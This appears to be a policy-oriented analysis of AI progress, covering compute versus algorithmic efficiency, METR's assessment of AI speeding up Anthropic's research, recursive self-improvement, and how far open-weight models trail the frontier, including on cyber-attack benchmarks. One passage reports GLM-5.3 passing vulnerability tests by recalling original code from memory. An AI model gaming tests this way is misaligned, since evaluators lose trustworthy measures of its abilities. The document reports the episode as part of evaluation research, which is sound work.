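| Algorithmic efficiency | 6-fold | 2.6 | 4.6 months |
| Effective compute | 24-fold | 4.6 | 2.6 months |

On these figures, better methods account for 56 per cent of the growth in effective compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an earlier paper, attributed only 5 to 40 per cent of the gains up to 2024 to new algorithms, and 60 to 95 per cent to more compute and training data. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one counts extra training data together with compute.

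### How fast training compute has grown

The fourfold rate is an average over years of uneven growth. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* describes a slowdown after 2018. One possible reason is that training runs beyond about 10^22 operations needed large dedicated clusters of chips, though Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation.

Growth in training compute faltered again in 2025. Each numbered GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations to continue the pattern. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. It was short of chips, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that at the start of that year OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics processors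 (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. A run of 10^27 operations would have taken at least 200,000 of them away from customers and experiments.

By You's calculation, keeping to the old pattern would require computing capacity to grow tenfold a year for a hundredfold larger model every two years, or almost fivefold a year for one every three years. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes nearly four years, unless developers devote a growing share of their chips to a single training run.

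### How to separate methods from compute

Ho and colleagues started from the capability scale behind the ECI. As Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* explains, the researchers combined the trend in capability with data on how much compute developers had used, then estimated how much of the improvement came from each source. A simple version of such a calculation is

capability = a + k × log₁₀ C + g × t

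Here t is the release date in years, k is the gain in points from ten times as much compute at a given date, and g is the yearly gain in points with compute held fixed. Gaining g points from compute alone would take 10^(g/k) times as much compute, so this factor is the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency.

The frontier was improving by 0.55 units a year on the original scale, or about 13 ECI points. Given fourfold annual growth in compute and sixfold annual growth in efficiency, about 6 of those points came from compute and 7 from better methods. This implies that a tenfold rise in effective compute adds roughly 10 points.

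Newer models usually have both better methods and more compute, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. If every model had exactly four times as much compute as the previous year's, any split of the credit would fit the data equally well. Researchers can separate the two effects only because some models used unusually large or small amounts of compute for their date, and developers often keep those figures secret. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. Sixfold is at most a rough central figure for the yearly rise in efficiency. With compute growing fourfold a year, methods would account for 44 per cent of the growth in effective compute if efficiency rose threefold a year, and 68 per cent if it rose 20-fold.

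"Algorithmic" may also be a misleading name for these gains. Epoch AI suggests that most of them could come from better training data. Others may come from a handful of changes that help more as training runs get larger. The main example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is the switch in 2017 and 2018 from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the basis of today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The same may be true of Chinchilla scaling, a correction developers made in 2022 to the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. Developers may have missed the mistake for years because it hardly mattered until training runs became huge.

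If a method halves the compute needed for a small training run and cuts it by nine-tenths for a large one, it makes a university's small runs twice as efficient and a leading company's large runs ten times as efficient. The measured gain from better methods then depends partly on how fast compute grew, so the contributions of methods and computing power can't be cleanly separated.

### Anthropic's figures for its own models

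In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave much better evidence about what drives the growth. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer. The company clarified that this operation count includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

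A Claude model below 10^26 operations used surprisingly little computing power. If the old hundredfold pattern held, GPT-4, released in March 2023, used around 10^25 operations. Fourfold growth a year would have brought the frontier to about 10^27 by the middle of 2026. The Claude model used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, so growth was no more than about twofold a year.

"Most" allows for exceptions, however. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the Mythos and Fable models and probably Opus 5.5 used more than 10^26 operations, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less. If that guess is right, Claude Opus 4.6 gives a rough check on the sixfold estimate. It scores 29 ECI points above GPT-4, and each tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 10 points, so the gap equals about three such increases. Extra compute supplied at most one of them. Better methods supplied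 the rest in just under three years, so efficiency grew about fivefold a year or faster.

Anthropic may not be typical. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors. McCandlish also said outsiders had overestimated the compute behind Claude. If they made the same mistake with other companies' recent models, compute has grown more slowly than the fourfold estimate, and better methods account for more of the progress.

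Kaplan also compared models' overall scores with their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any post-training. Lower is better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for OpenAI's models, scored on Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
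| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had much better pre-training but scored 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were also almost equally good at predicting text, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

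These comparisons show how much post-training can add, but not all of the 22 points are a gain in efficiency, since reinforcement learning uses compute too. Pre-training is also still improving. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model had a much lower loss and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2.

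Even a small final training run can depend on a great deal of computing power, because researchers have to test ideas before they know which ones work. McCandlish and Kaplan both say that compute remains essential to AI research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats better methods as partly a product of spending on compute, so slower growth in compute also slows improvement in methods. On that view, the 56 per cent of growth credited to methods would not necessarily have happened without more chips.

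### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI can now do some of this research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new models. They saw training records, headcounts, spending on AI agents and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key employees. METR published its conclusions on 5 November.

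Using scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, METR estimates that progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brings about as much progress as two years did before. Taking other evidence into account as well, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

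METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. According to Infobae, it attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but calls that estimate very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

The 80 per cent is a share of the increase in pace, not of Anthropic's total progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace would have been about 1.2 without it. AI use therefore makes the company progress roughly 1.6 times as fast as it otherwise would.

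Anthropic's employees reported far larger effects. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and how it framed its questions. Even accurate answers would not show how much faster the company is moving, because someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait days for an experiment to finish.

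Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, so it isn't confident in this finding.

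Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of what is missing, including the division of progress among compute, data and algorithms, which outsiders would need to test the 80 per cent figure. It also lists estimates of how much training had sped up, forecasts for future models and the analysis of several bottlenecks.

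METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration in the company's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Redactions make METR's numbers hard to verify, but its disagreement with the report suggests that it was not simply repeating the company's account.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

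A company can also speed up by hiring more researchers and giving them more chips for experiments. METR's confidence about compute applies only to the growth of training compute, so it doesn't rule out this explanation. Xataka mentions hiring as another possible cause.

If every tenfold rise in spending adds the same number of ECI points, spending that grows tenfold a year produces steady progress, and progress speeds up only if spending grows faster than before. Revenue gives a rough idea of what companies can spend. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier developers other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026.

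Total revenue growth sped up mainly because Anthropic, whose own revenue had been growing about tenfold a year all along, became a larger part of the total. The speed-up seems to support the idea that faster-growing inputs caused the acceleration in AI progress, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's progress in particular accelerated. Figures for Anthropic's research staff and experimental compute would be a better test, and METR saw data on both.

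There is more support for the explanation that Anthropic was partly catching up after what METR suspects was an unusually slow period. Public ECI scores allow a rough comparison between Anthropic and the overall frontier. Both series start with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130 in June 2024, and end with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 in November 2026. In late 2025, Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 150, while the overall leader, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 155.1.

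| | Points per year, June 2024 to late 2025 | Points per year, late 2025 to November 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best model | 14 | 24 | 1.7 |
| Best model from any company | 17 | 21 | 1.2 |

Anthropic went from 5 points behind the leader to level with or ahead of everyone, so it sped up more than the frontier did. The frontier's lower ratio is sensitive to GPT-5.2 Pro's score. If the true score were two points higher, the frontier would not have sped up at all, and if it were two points lower, the ratio would be about 1.5. Public scores also leave out unreleased models, and including them raised METR's estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9. Still, a government that plans around METR's figure should not assume that the whole frontier is moving twice as fast as a year ago.

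The economist Robin Hanson's *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, lists further possible explanations, including a one-time jump, tuning to the benchmarks and a shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning. The shift towards reinforcement learning fits Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o with o3, though the improvement between those models came before METR's baseline period ended. A one-time jump would be the best news for programmes trying to keep pace, because progress would then slow again. Two or three more generations of models should show whether it has slowed.

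### Whether the process can sustain itself

AI that improves AI research creates a feedback loop, because better models help researchers build even better ones. Whether this leads to ever faster progress depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces. Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expresses this with elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 per cent change in another.

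Suppose a 10 per cent improvement in AI raises research output by 8 per cent (an elasticity of 0.8), and this extra output makes the next AI 7.2 per cent better (an elasticity of 0.9). Each improvement is then 0.72 times the one before, which is the product of the two elasticities. The next two rounds add about 5.2 and 3.7 per cent, and the total improvement eventually levels off at roughly 36 per cent. If the product were above 1, each round would add more than the last and the acceleration would sustain itself.

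Wu's rough calculation from existing data puts the loops below that threshold, though they appear to be getting stronger. This is compatible with METR's finding, because a loop can speed up research considerably without crossing the threshold. The calculation dates from September, before METR published its evidence. Wu adds that AI could become much better at the benchmarks used in AI research without becoming equally useful elsewhere in the economy.

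### Which gains reach followers

A follower can't use a leading company's extra chips and has to buy or rent its own, but better methods reduce the number it needs. If 10^27 operations take at least 200,000 chips, as You estimated, then 10^26 operations take about 20,000 of the same chips over the same period. A well-funded national programme could conceivably afford that many. But a run of that size reaches the frontier only with methods like Anthropic's, and a programme that spends its whole budget on one run has no money left for the experiments that produce such methods.

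Published methods spread. Google's researchers described the Transformer in a public paper, and any university could use it. But laboratories with less computing power gain less from methods that work best at large scale, so even a published discovery can widen the gap between a company with 100,000 chips and a laboratory with 500.

Developers now keep many of their best methods secret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly by arguing that disclosure "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Followers can still benefit from secret methods, but later, when employees change jobs or a released model shows competitors that an approach works and is worth searching for.

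The AI systems that do research inside the leading companies are even harder to share. A follower can pay to use the best public models, and its research will speed up as they improve, but it can't use unreleased ones. Anthropic's internal model from August was still unreleased in early December, so the company could use it for at least three months while followers couldn't buy access. The leaders can also afford to run far more copies. Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, guesses that they use their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as the public does.

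A follower falls further behind in efficiency when some methods never reach it, or reach it with a growing delay. A constant delay does not by itself widen the gap. If every method arrives a year late, the follower's efficiency still grows sixfold a year. But suppose it receives only half of the leaders' yearly doublings in efficiency. Its efficiency then grows about 2.4-fold a year. To match the leaders' 24-fold growth in effective compute, it would have to increase its training compute almost tenfold a year, while the leaders increase theirs fourfold.

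## How far behind the followers are, and how that is measured

A follower with fewer chips and later access to good methods will trail the leaders, and researchers usually express the gap in months. To convert test scores into months, they need to know when the frontier reached each level. Most published estimates are for open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese.

### From a gap in scores to a lag in months

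Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it scored 157.3 on the ECI in Epoch AI's September data. Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier had passed 157.3 around 10 February, so Kimi K3 was 5.1 months behind. When the trend is a straight line, dividing the gap in points by the slope gives the same answer. On launch day the line was 6.06 points above Kimi K3 and rising by 14.2 points a year, and 12 × 6.06 / 14.2 is 5.1 months.

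Frontier scores don't rise in a straight line, however. The first model to score above Kimi K3's 157.3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, on 5 March, which puts Kimi K3 only 4.4 months behind. Dividing the score gap by the slope can be even less accurate when the frontier has just jumped. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is 16.7 points above Kimi K3's, or 14 months of progress at the usual pace, but in early December only nine months had passed since GPT-5.4 Pro came out. When the data allow it, it is safer to measure from the date a frontier model first passed the follower's score.

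The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and the trend line passed those levels in early December 2025 and mid-April 2026. Even if the trend line were exact, the lag at launch could have been anywhere from 3 to 7 months, so a one-month difference between two followers means very little.

A follower's lag also grows by a day every day until it releases a better model. Suppose a developer is 3 months behind whenever it launches a model and launches one every 6 months. Its lag grows from 3 months to 9 before each new release and averages 6, so an estimate made on launch day measures the lag at its smallest.

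### The latest estimates

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first matched or beat its score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level at the start of September. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

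Epoch AI's most recent general estimate, covering January to May 2026, put open-weight models an average of four months behind the frontier. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the frontier was not significantly better. It refitted the ECI many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open-weight model as level with an older frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the refits. The average lag rose to six months when Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's central score to be higher.

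The stricter figure seems better for planning, because an open-weight model can pass the 5 per cent test and still probably be weaker than the model it is compared with. The average gap over those months was 8 ECI points. At 14 points a year, that is about seven months of progress, much closer to the stricter figure of six months than to the looser figure of four.

Estimated lags tend to be longer for particular skills. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), used a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model on that index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a September test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, in which open-weight models trailed by about 7 months.

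All these figures apply only if there is enough hardware to run the best models. Tom's Hardware reports that on Mozilla's chart, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below it.

Followers outside China and the United States can be much further behind. Mistral Medium 3.5, which the French company Mistral released in April 2026, has an ECI score of 142.5. OpenAI's o1 passed that level in December 2024, 16 months earlier.

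### How the lag depends on the skill

Several groups tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released on 16 June 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described its tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* calculates lags from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The ECI row uses the first model to score higher.

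| Measure | Comparable closed model | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| ECI | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

The longest of these lags is twice the shortest, for the same model on the same day. In cybersecurity, AISI found a longer lag on multi-step attacks than on short tasks. AISI treats the multi-step result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall, but Epoch AI's estimates suggest the opposite, so it would be rash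 to call cybersecurity a general strength or weakness of open-weight models.

Kimi K3 was a clearer case of uneven ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the launch, used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and awards credit for each stage towards a working attack. The Last Ones is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

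| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | well above Kimi K3 |
| Flaws on which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full break-ins by Kimi K3 and the two best US models | | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

On the ECI, Kimi K3 was four or five months behind the leaders. On the hardest part of ExploitBench it scored zero, while the leaders succeeded about half the time. A zero can't be converted into months because it gives only a minimum for the gap. The score counts only finished attacks, so it leaves out the progress Kimi K3 made on the earlier stages.

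The comparison has other weaknesses. The institutes could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and they based its overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the US models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that Kimi K3 was therefore compared with more capable versions of the US models than customers can use. The simulated network also had no defenders.

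Followers did not stay at zero for long. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it could build complete attacks much as Claude Mythos Preview could. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the numbers are specific. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives 50 successes in 410 attempts on ExploitBench for GLM-5.3 and 56 in 410 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so the lag on this skill was about four months. Lee and Barry's estimate of 6 to 7 months for the same model covers a wider set of cyber tests.

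### Whether the lag has shrunk

Epoch AI's ECI scores also track Chinese developers over time. Each model below was the best Chinese model when it came out. The lag is the time from the release of the first frontier model with at least the same score to the Chinese model's release, and the last column gives the score gap to the best model available that day.

| Model | Released | ECI | Lag at release | Gap in points |
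|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | 14 months | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1 month | 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 7 months | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 6 months | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4 months | 5 |

The lag in months fell a lot between early 2024 and early 2025, and has gone up and down since. But the gap in points was smaller in May 2024, when the lag was 14 months, than in July 2026, when it was 4 months. The frontier hardly moved in the year after GPT-4, so a model slightly worse than GPT-4 was more than a year behind. By 2026 the frontier was moving as far in a few months as it had in that year. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* puts that model at least four months behind, and probably six, and remarks that the months are fewer than before but "denser".

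The low point in the gap, in January 2025, is less certain than it appears. DeepSeek-R1 scored between o1-preview, released in September 2024, and o1, released that December, so the ECI puts it about a month behind. Raschka's index puts it 130 days behind, counting from o1-preview's release. A small change in R1's score moves the matching date by three months, because OpenAI released no model between o1-preview and o1 that would have narrowed the range.

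Other estimates disagree about whether the lag has grown or shrunk since then. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of 3 months and 7 points since January 2023, slightly less than its figure for early 2026. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months by the summer of 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb's lags peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and have since fallen to 2–3.5 months. The safest conclusion is that open-weight models have stayed roughly three to seven months behind for two years, with no steady trend.

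Whether open-weight models are on course to catch up with closed ones depends on which estimate of frontier growth is used. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla estimates that open-weight models' time horizons double every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5. At those rates, open-weight models, which start 4.4 months behind, would draw level in about 11 months. But METR's November figure for the frontier is a doubling every 3.6 months. If that is right, closed models' time horizons are growing slightly faster than Mozilla's rate for open-weight ones, and the open-weight models would not catch up.

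No single set of tests suits every year, so SemiAnalysis divided the history into eras and compared the models of 2022 to 2024 on the benchmarks that mattered then.

### Why the true lag is probably longer

Published lags are measured from the date a closed model becomes public. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI gives this as a reason its own estimate may be too low. Followers also hold back finished models, so the error is the difference between the two delays. If a leader keeps a model for four months before release and a follower keeps one for a month, the published lag is three months too short.

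The frontier that matters to a government may be the best model it can buy access to, and that frontier can move backwards. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it shut the models off for everybody. Without Claude Fable 5, the top ECI score was GPT-5.5 Pro's, which was only 0.8 points lower, or about three weeks of progress. Losing every American model would set a government back further, to the lag of open-weight models.

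Tuning models to public tests also makes followers look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones but 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. Some of this large difference may have nothing to do with tuning, because the comparison uses only about 110 scores and the public and private benchmarks test different skills.

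A model can also be trained on the answers to a test by accident. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports on tests by the security company Irregular, which planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Comparing the altered program with the remembered original makes the flaw much easier to spot. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memorisation inflates the scores of both open and closed models. It makes the lag look shorter only if it helps the followers more.

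Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to assess. A distilled model may copy the stronger model's answers to familiar problems but fail on new ones. A White House memorandum of April 2026 argued this, saying that such models "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, citing GLM-5.1's cyber abilities.

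Kimi K3 fits the memorandum's description better. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot partly distilled it from Claude and expects it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks, and The Decoder suggests distillation may explain its poor results on exploits. Simply being behind the frontier would explain those results equally well. In April 2026, AISI saw one of the biggest jumps in cyber ability it had ever measured, and a follower four or five months behind would not have made that jump by July. GLM-5.3's results a month later favour the time lag over distillation as the explanation, at least for exploits.

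AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them, which would make their measured lag too long. But the errors that make the lag look too short seem larger, so a government choosing a single estimate for the best open-weight models would do better to assume a lag of six months than three.

### What 95 per cent of the frontier means

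Some governments state their goal as a percentage instead, and South Korea's is 95 per cent of the frontier. How many months that allows depends on the scale. For a quantity that doubles every D months, a follower at a fraction q of the frontier has a lag of

L = D × log₂(1/q)

With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a follower whose time horizon is 95% of the leader's (q = 0.95) has a lag, L, of 0.27 months, or 8 days. Every follower is much further behind than that.

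For a score S that rises by r points a year, the formula is

L = 12 × (1 − q) × S / r

The frontier score on the ECI is 174 and is rising by 14 points a year. A model at 95 per cent of the frontier would score 165.3, which is 8.7 points, or 7.5 months, behind. That lag is nearly 30 times as long as the lag at 95 per cent of the frontier on time horizons.

The ECI figure depends on Epoch AI's arbitrary choice of zero. The scale's original zero was WinoGrande's difficulty, which is about 87 on the current scale. Measured from there, Claude Fable 5.2 has only 87 points. Five per cent of that is 4.35, so the permitted lag is 3.7 months. Changing the size of the unit doesn't affect the lag, because it changes S and r by the same factor.

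Percentages of a test score are no better. By Ho and colleagues' formula, on a benchmark with a slope of 1:

| Measure | Frontier | 95 per cent of it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 27 hours | 25.7 hours | 8 days |
| ECI | 174 | 165.3 | 7.5 months |
| ECI with zero at WinoGrande's difficulty | 87 | 82.7 | 3.7 months |
| Benchmark the leader has half solved | 50% | 47.5% | 2 months |
| Benchmark the leader has nearly solved | 94% | 89.3% | 13 months |

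The last two rows again assume that the frontier gains 14 ECI points a year. A developer free to choose its benchmark would choose one close to saturation.

Even if the ECI scale is never revised, the lag that a 5 per cent gap permits will change. As the ECI rises, 5 per cent of it becomes more points, so at a steady pace the permitted lag grows by 0.6 months every year. If the frontier's pace doubled, the lag would halve, to 3.7 months. Something like this has already happened. Because the top score jumped in the autumn, Epoch AI's September trend line had passed 165.3 only three months before December. A follower with that score would therefore be about 3 months behind by date, but 7.5 months behind if the gap in points is divided by the frontier's pace.

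High percentages are also easy to get on the ECI. Kimi K3 had 97 per cent of the leader's score when it came out, but by the rule of five points per doubling, it could finish tasks only about half as long as the leader could. Mistral Medium 3.5 had 88 per cent and was 16 months behind. A target in months would not depend on where the scale's zero is set. For instance, a government could require its developers to match the best model that was public six months earlier, on tests they had not seen.

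## How much computing power a follower needs to hold its distance

If a government sets its target in months, the computing power it needs depends on how fast the frontier is growing, what share of the leaders' compute the follower has and how late it learns their methods. A simple model combining these three factors is only an illustration, but it shows why some targets require far more computing power than others.

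### A formula for the lag

Suppose the leaders' training compute grows fourfold a year and their algorithmic efficiency sixfold, as in the estimates above. Taking natural logarithms gives yearly growth rates that can be added, with c = ln 4 = 1.39 for compute and a = ln 6 = 1.79 for efficiency. The logarithm of the frontier's effective compute therefore rises by c + a = 3.18 a year.

The follower has 1/R of the leaders' compute, which puts it ln R below them on this scale. It also learns each method d years late, which puts it another a × d below. Its lag, L, is the time the frontier took to cover the whole distance:

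L = (ln R + a × d) / (c + a)

With a hundredth of the leaders' compute (R = 100) and methods that arrive half a year late, the lag is (4.61 + 0.90) / 3.18, or 1.7 years. The calculation also works without logarithms. Methods improve sixfold a year, so a half-year delay is a factor of √6, or 2.4, and the follower has about 245 times less effective compute than the leaders. The frontier grows 24-fold a year, so it takes 1.7 years to grow 245-fold.

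Rearranging the formula gives the compute that a follower needs for a chosen lag, as a share of the leaders':

| Target lag | Methods arrive at once | Six months late | A year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1.2 times as much |
| 12 months | 1/24 | 1/10 | 1/4 |
| 18 months | 1/118 | 1/48 | 1/20 |
| 24 months | 1/576 | 1/235 | 1/96 |

Each six-month cut in the lag requires about five times as much compute. To stay within six months of the leaders, a follower that learns everything a year late would need more compute than they have.

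### What it costs to stop the lag growing

If the follower's compute grows as fast as the leaders', R stays the same and so does the lag. If its compute stays flat, ln R rises by c each year, and the lag grows by c/(c + a) = 0.44 years, or about five months, every year.

Fourfold growth a year may be a little low. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the follower with a hundredth of the compute is 19 months behind instead of 21, because the frontier covers the same distance sooner. But a follower whose compute stays flat falls nearly six months further behind each year.

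A flat budget in money does better than that, because chips get cheaper. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. With that improvement and the fivefold rate, the yearly change in the lag depends on how fast the follower's spending grows:

| Follower's spending | Follower's compute | Change in lag each year |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | grows 1.5-fold | 4.3 months longer |
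| Doubles every year | grows 3-fold | 1.8 months longer |
| Grows 3.5-fold every year | grows about 5-fold | roughly none |

The last row matches the leaders' growth rate. The cost of training a frontier model has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, compared with 2.4-fold a year since 2016, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. A programme that starts with €100 million a year and keeps up with that growth needs €4.3 billion a year three years later, an increase that few finance ministries would commit to in advance.

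The leaders can't keep this up indefinitely either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's working AI compute at 15 to 20 per cent at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share will reach about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the chip industry. A follower with a flat budget would then lose ground more slowly, but its existing gap would amount to a longer lag in months because the frontier would take longer to cover the same distance.

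### If methods matter more than compute

Kaplan's disclosure about Claude suggests that compute has recently contributed less than the fourfold figure implies, at least at Anthropic. Suppose the frontier's effective compute still grows 24-fold a year, but as the product of twofold growth in compute and twelvefold growth in efficiency:

| | Compute 4-fold, efficiency 6-fold | Compute 2-fold, efficiency 12-fold |
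|---|---|---|
| Lag with R = 100 and methods six months late | 21 months | 22 months |
| Added each year if compute stays flat | 5.2 months | 2.6 months |
| Added if methods arrive a further year late | 6.8 months | 9.4 months |
| Extra compute needed to make up for a six-month delay | 2.4 times | 3.5 times |

When methods matter more, the lag hardly changes, but it has different causes. A follower with a flat budget falls behind half as fast, and secrecy does more damage. Hiring people who know the leaders' methods may then shorten the lag more cheaply than buying chips.

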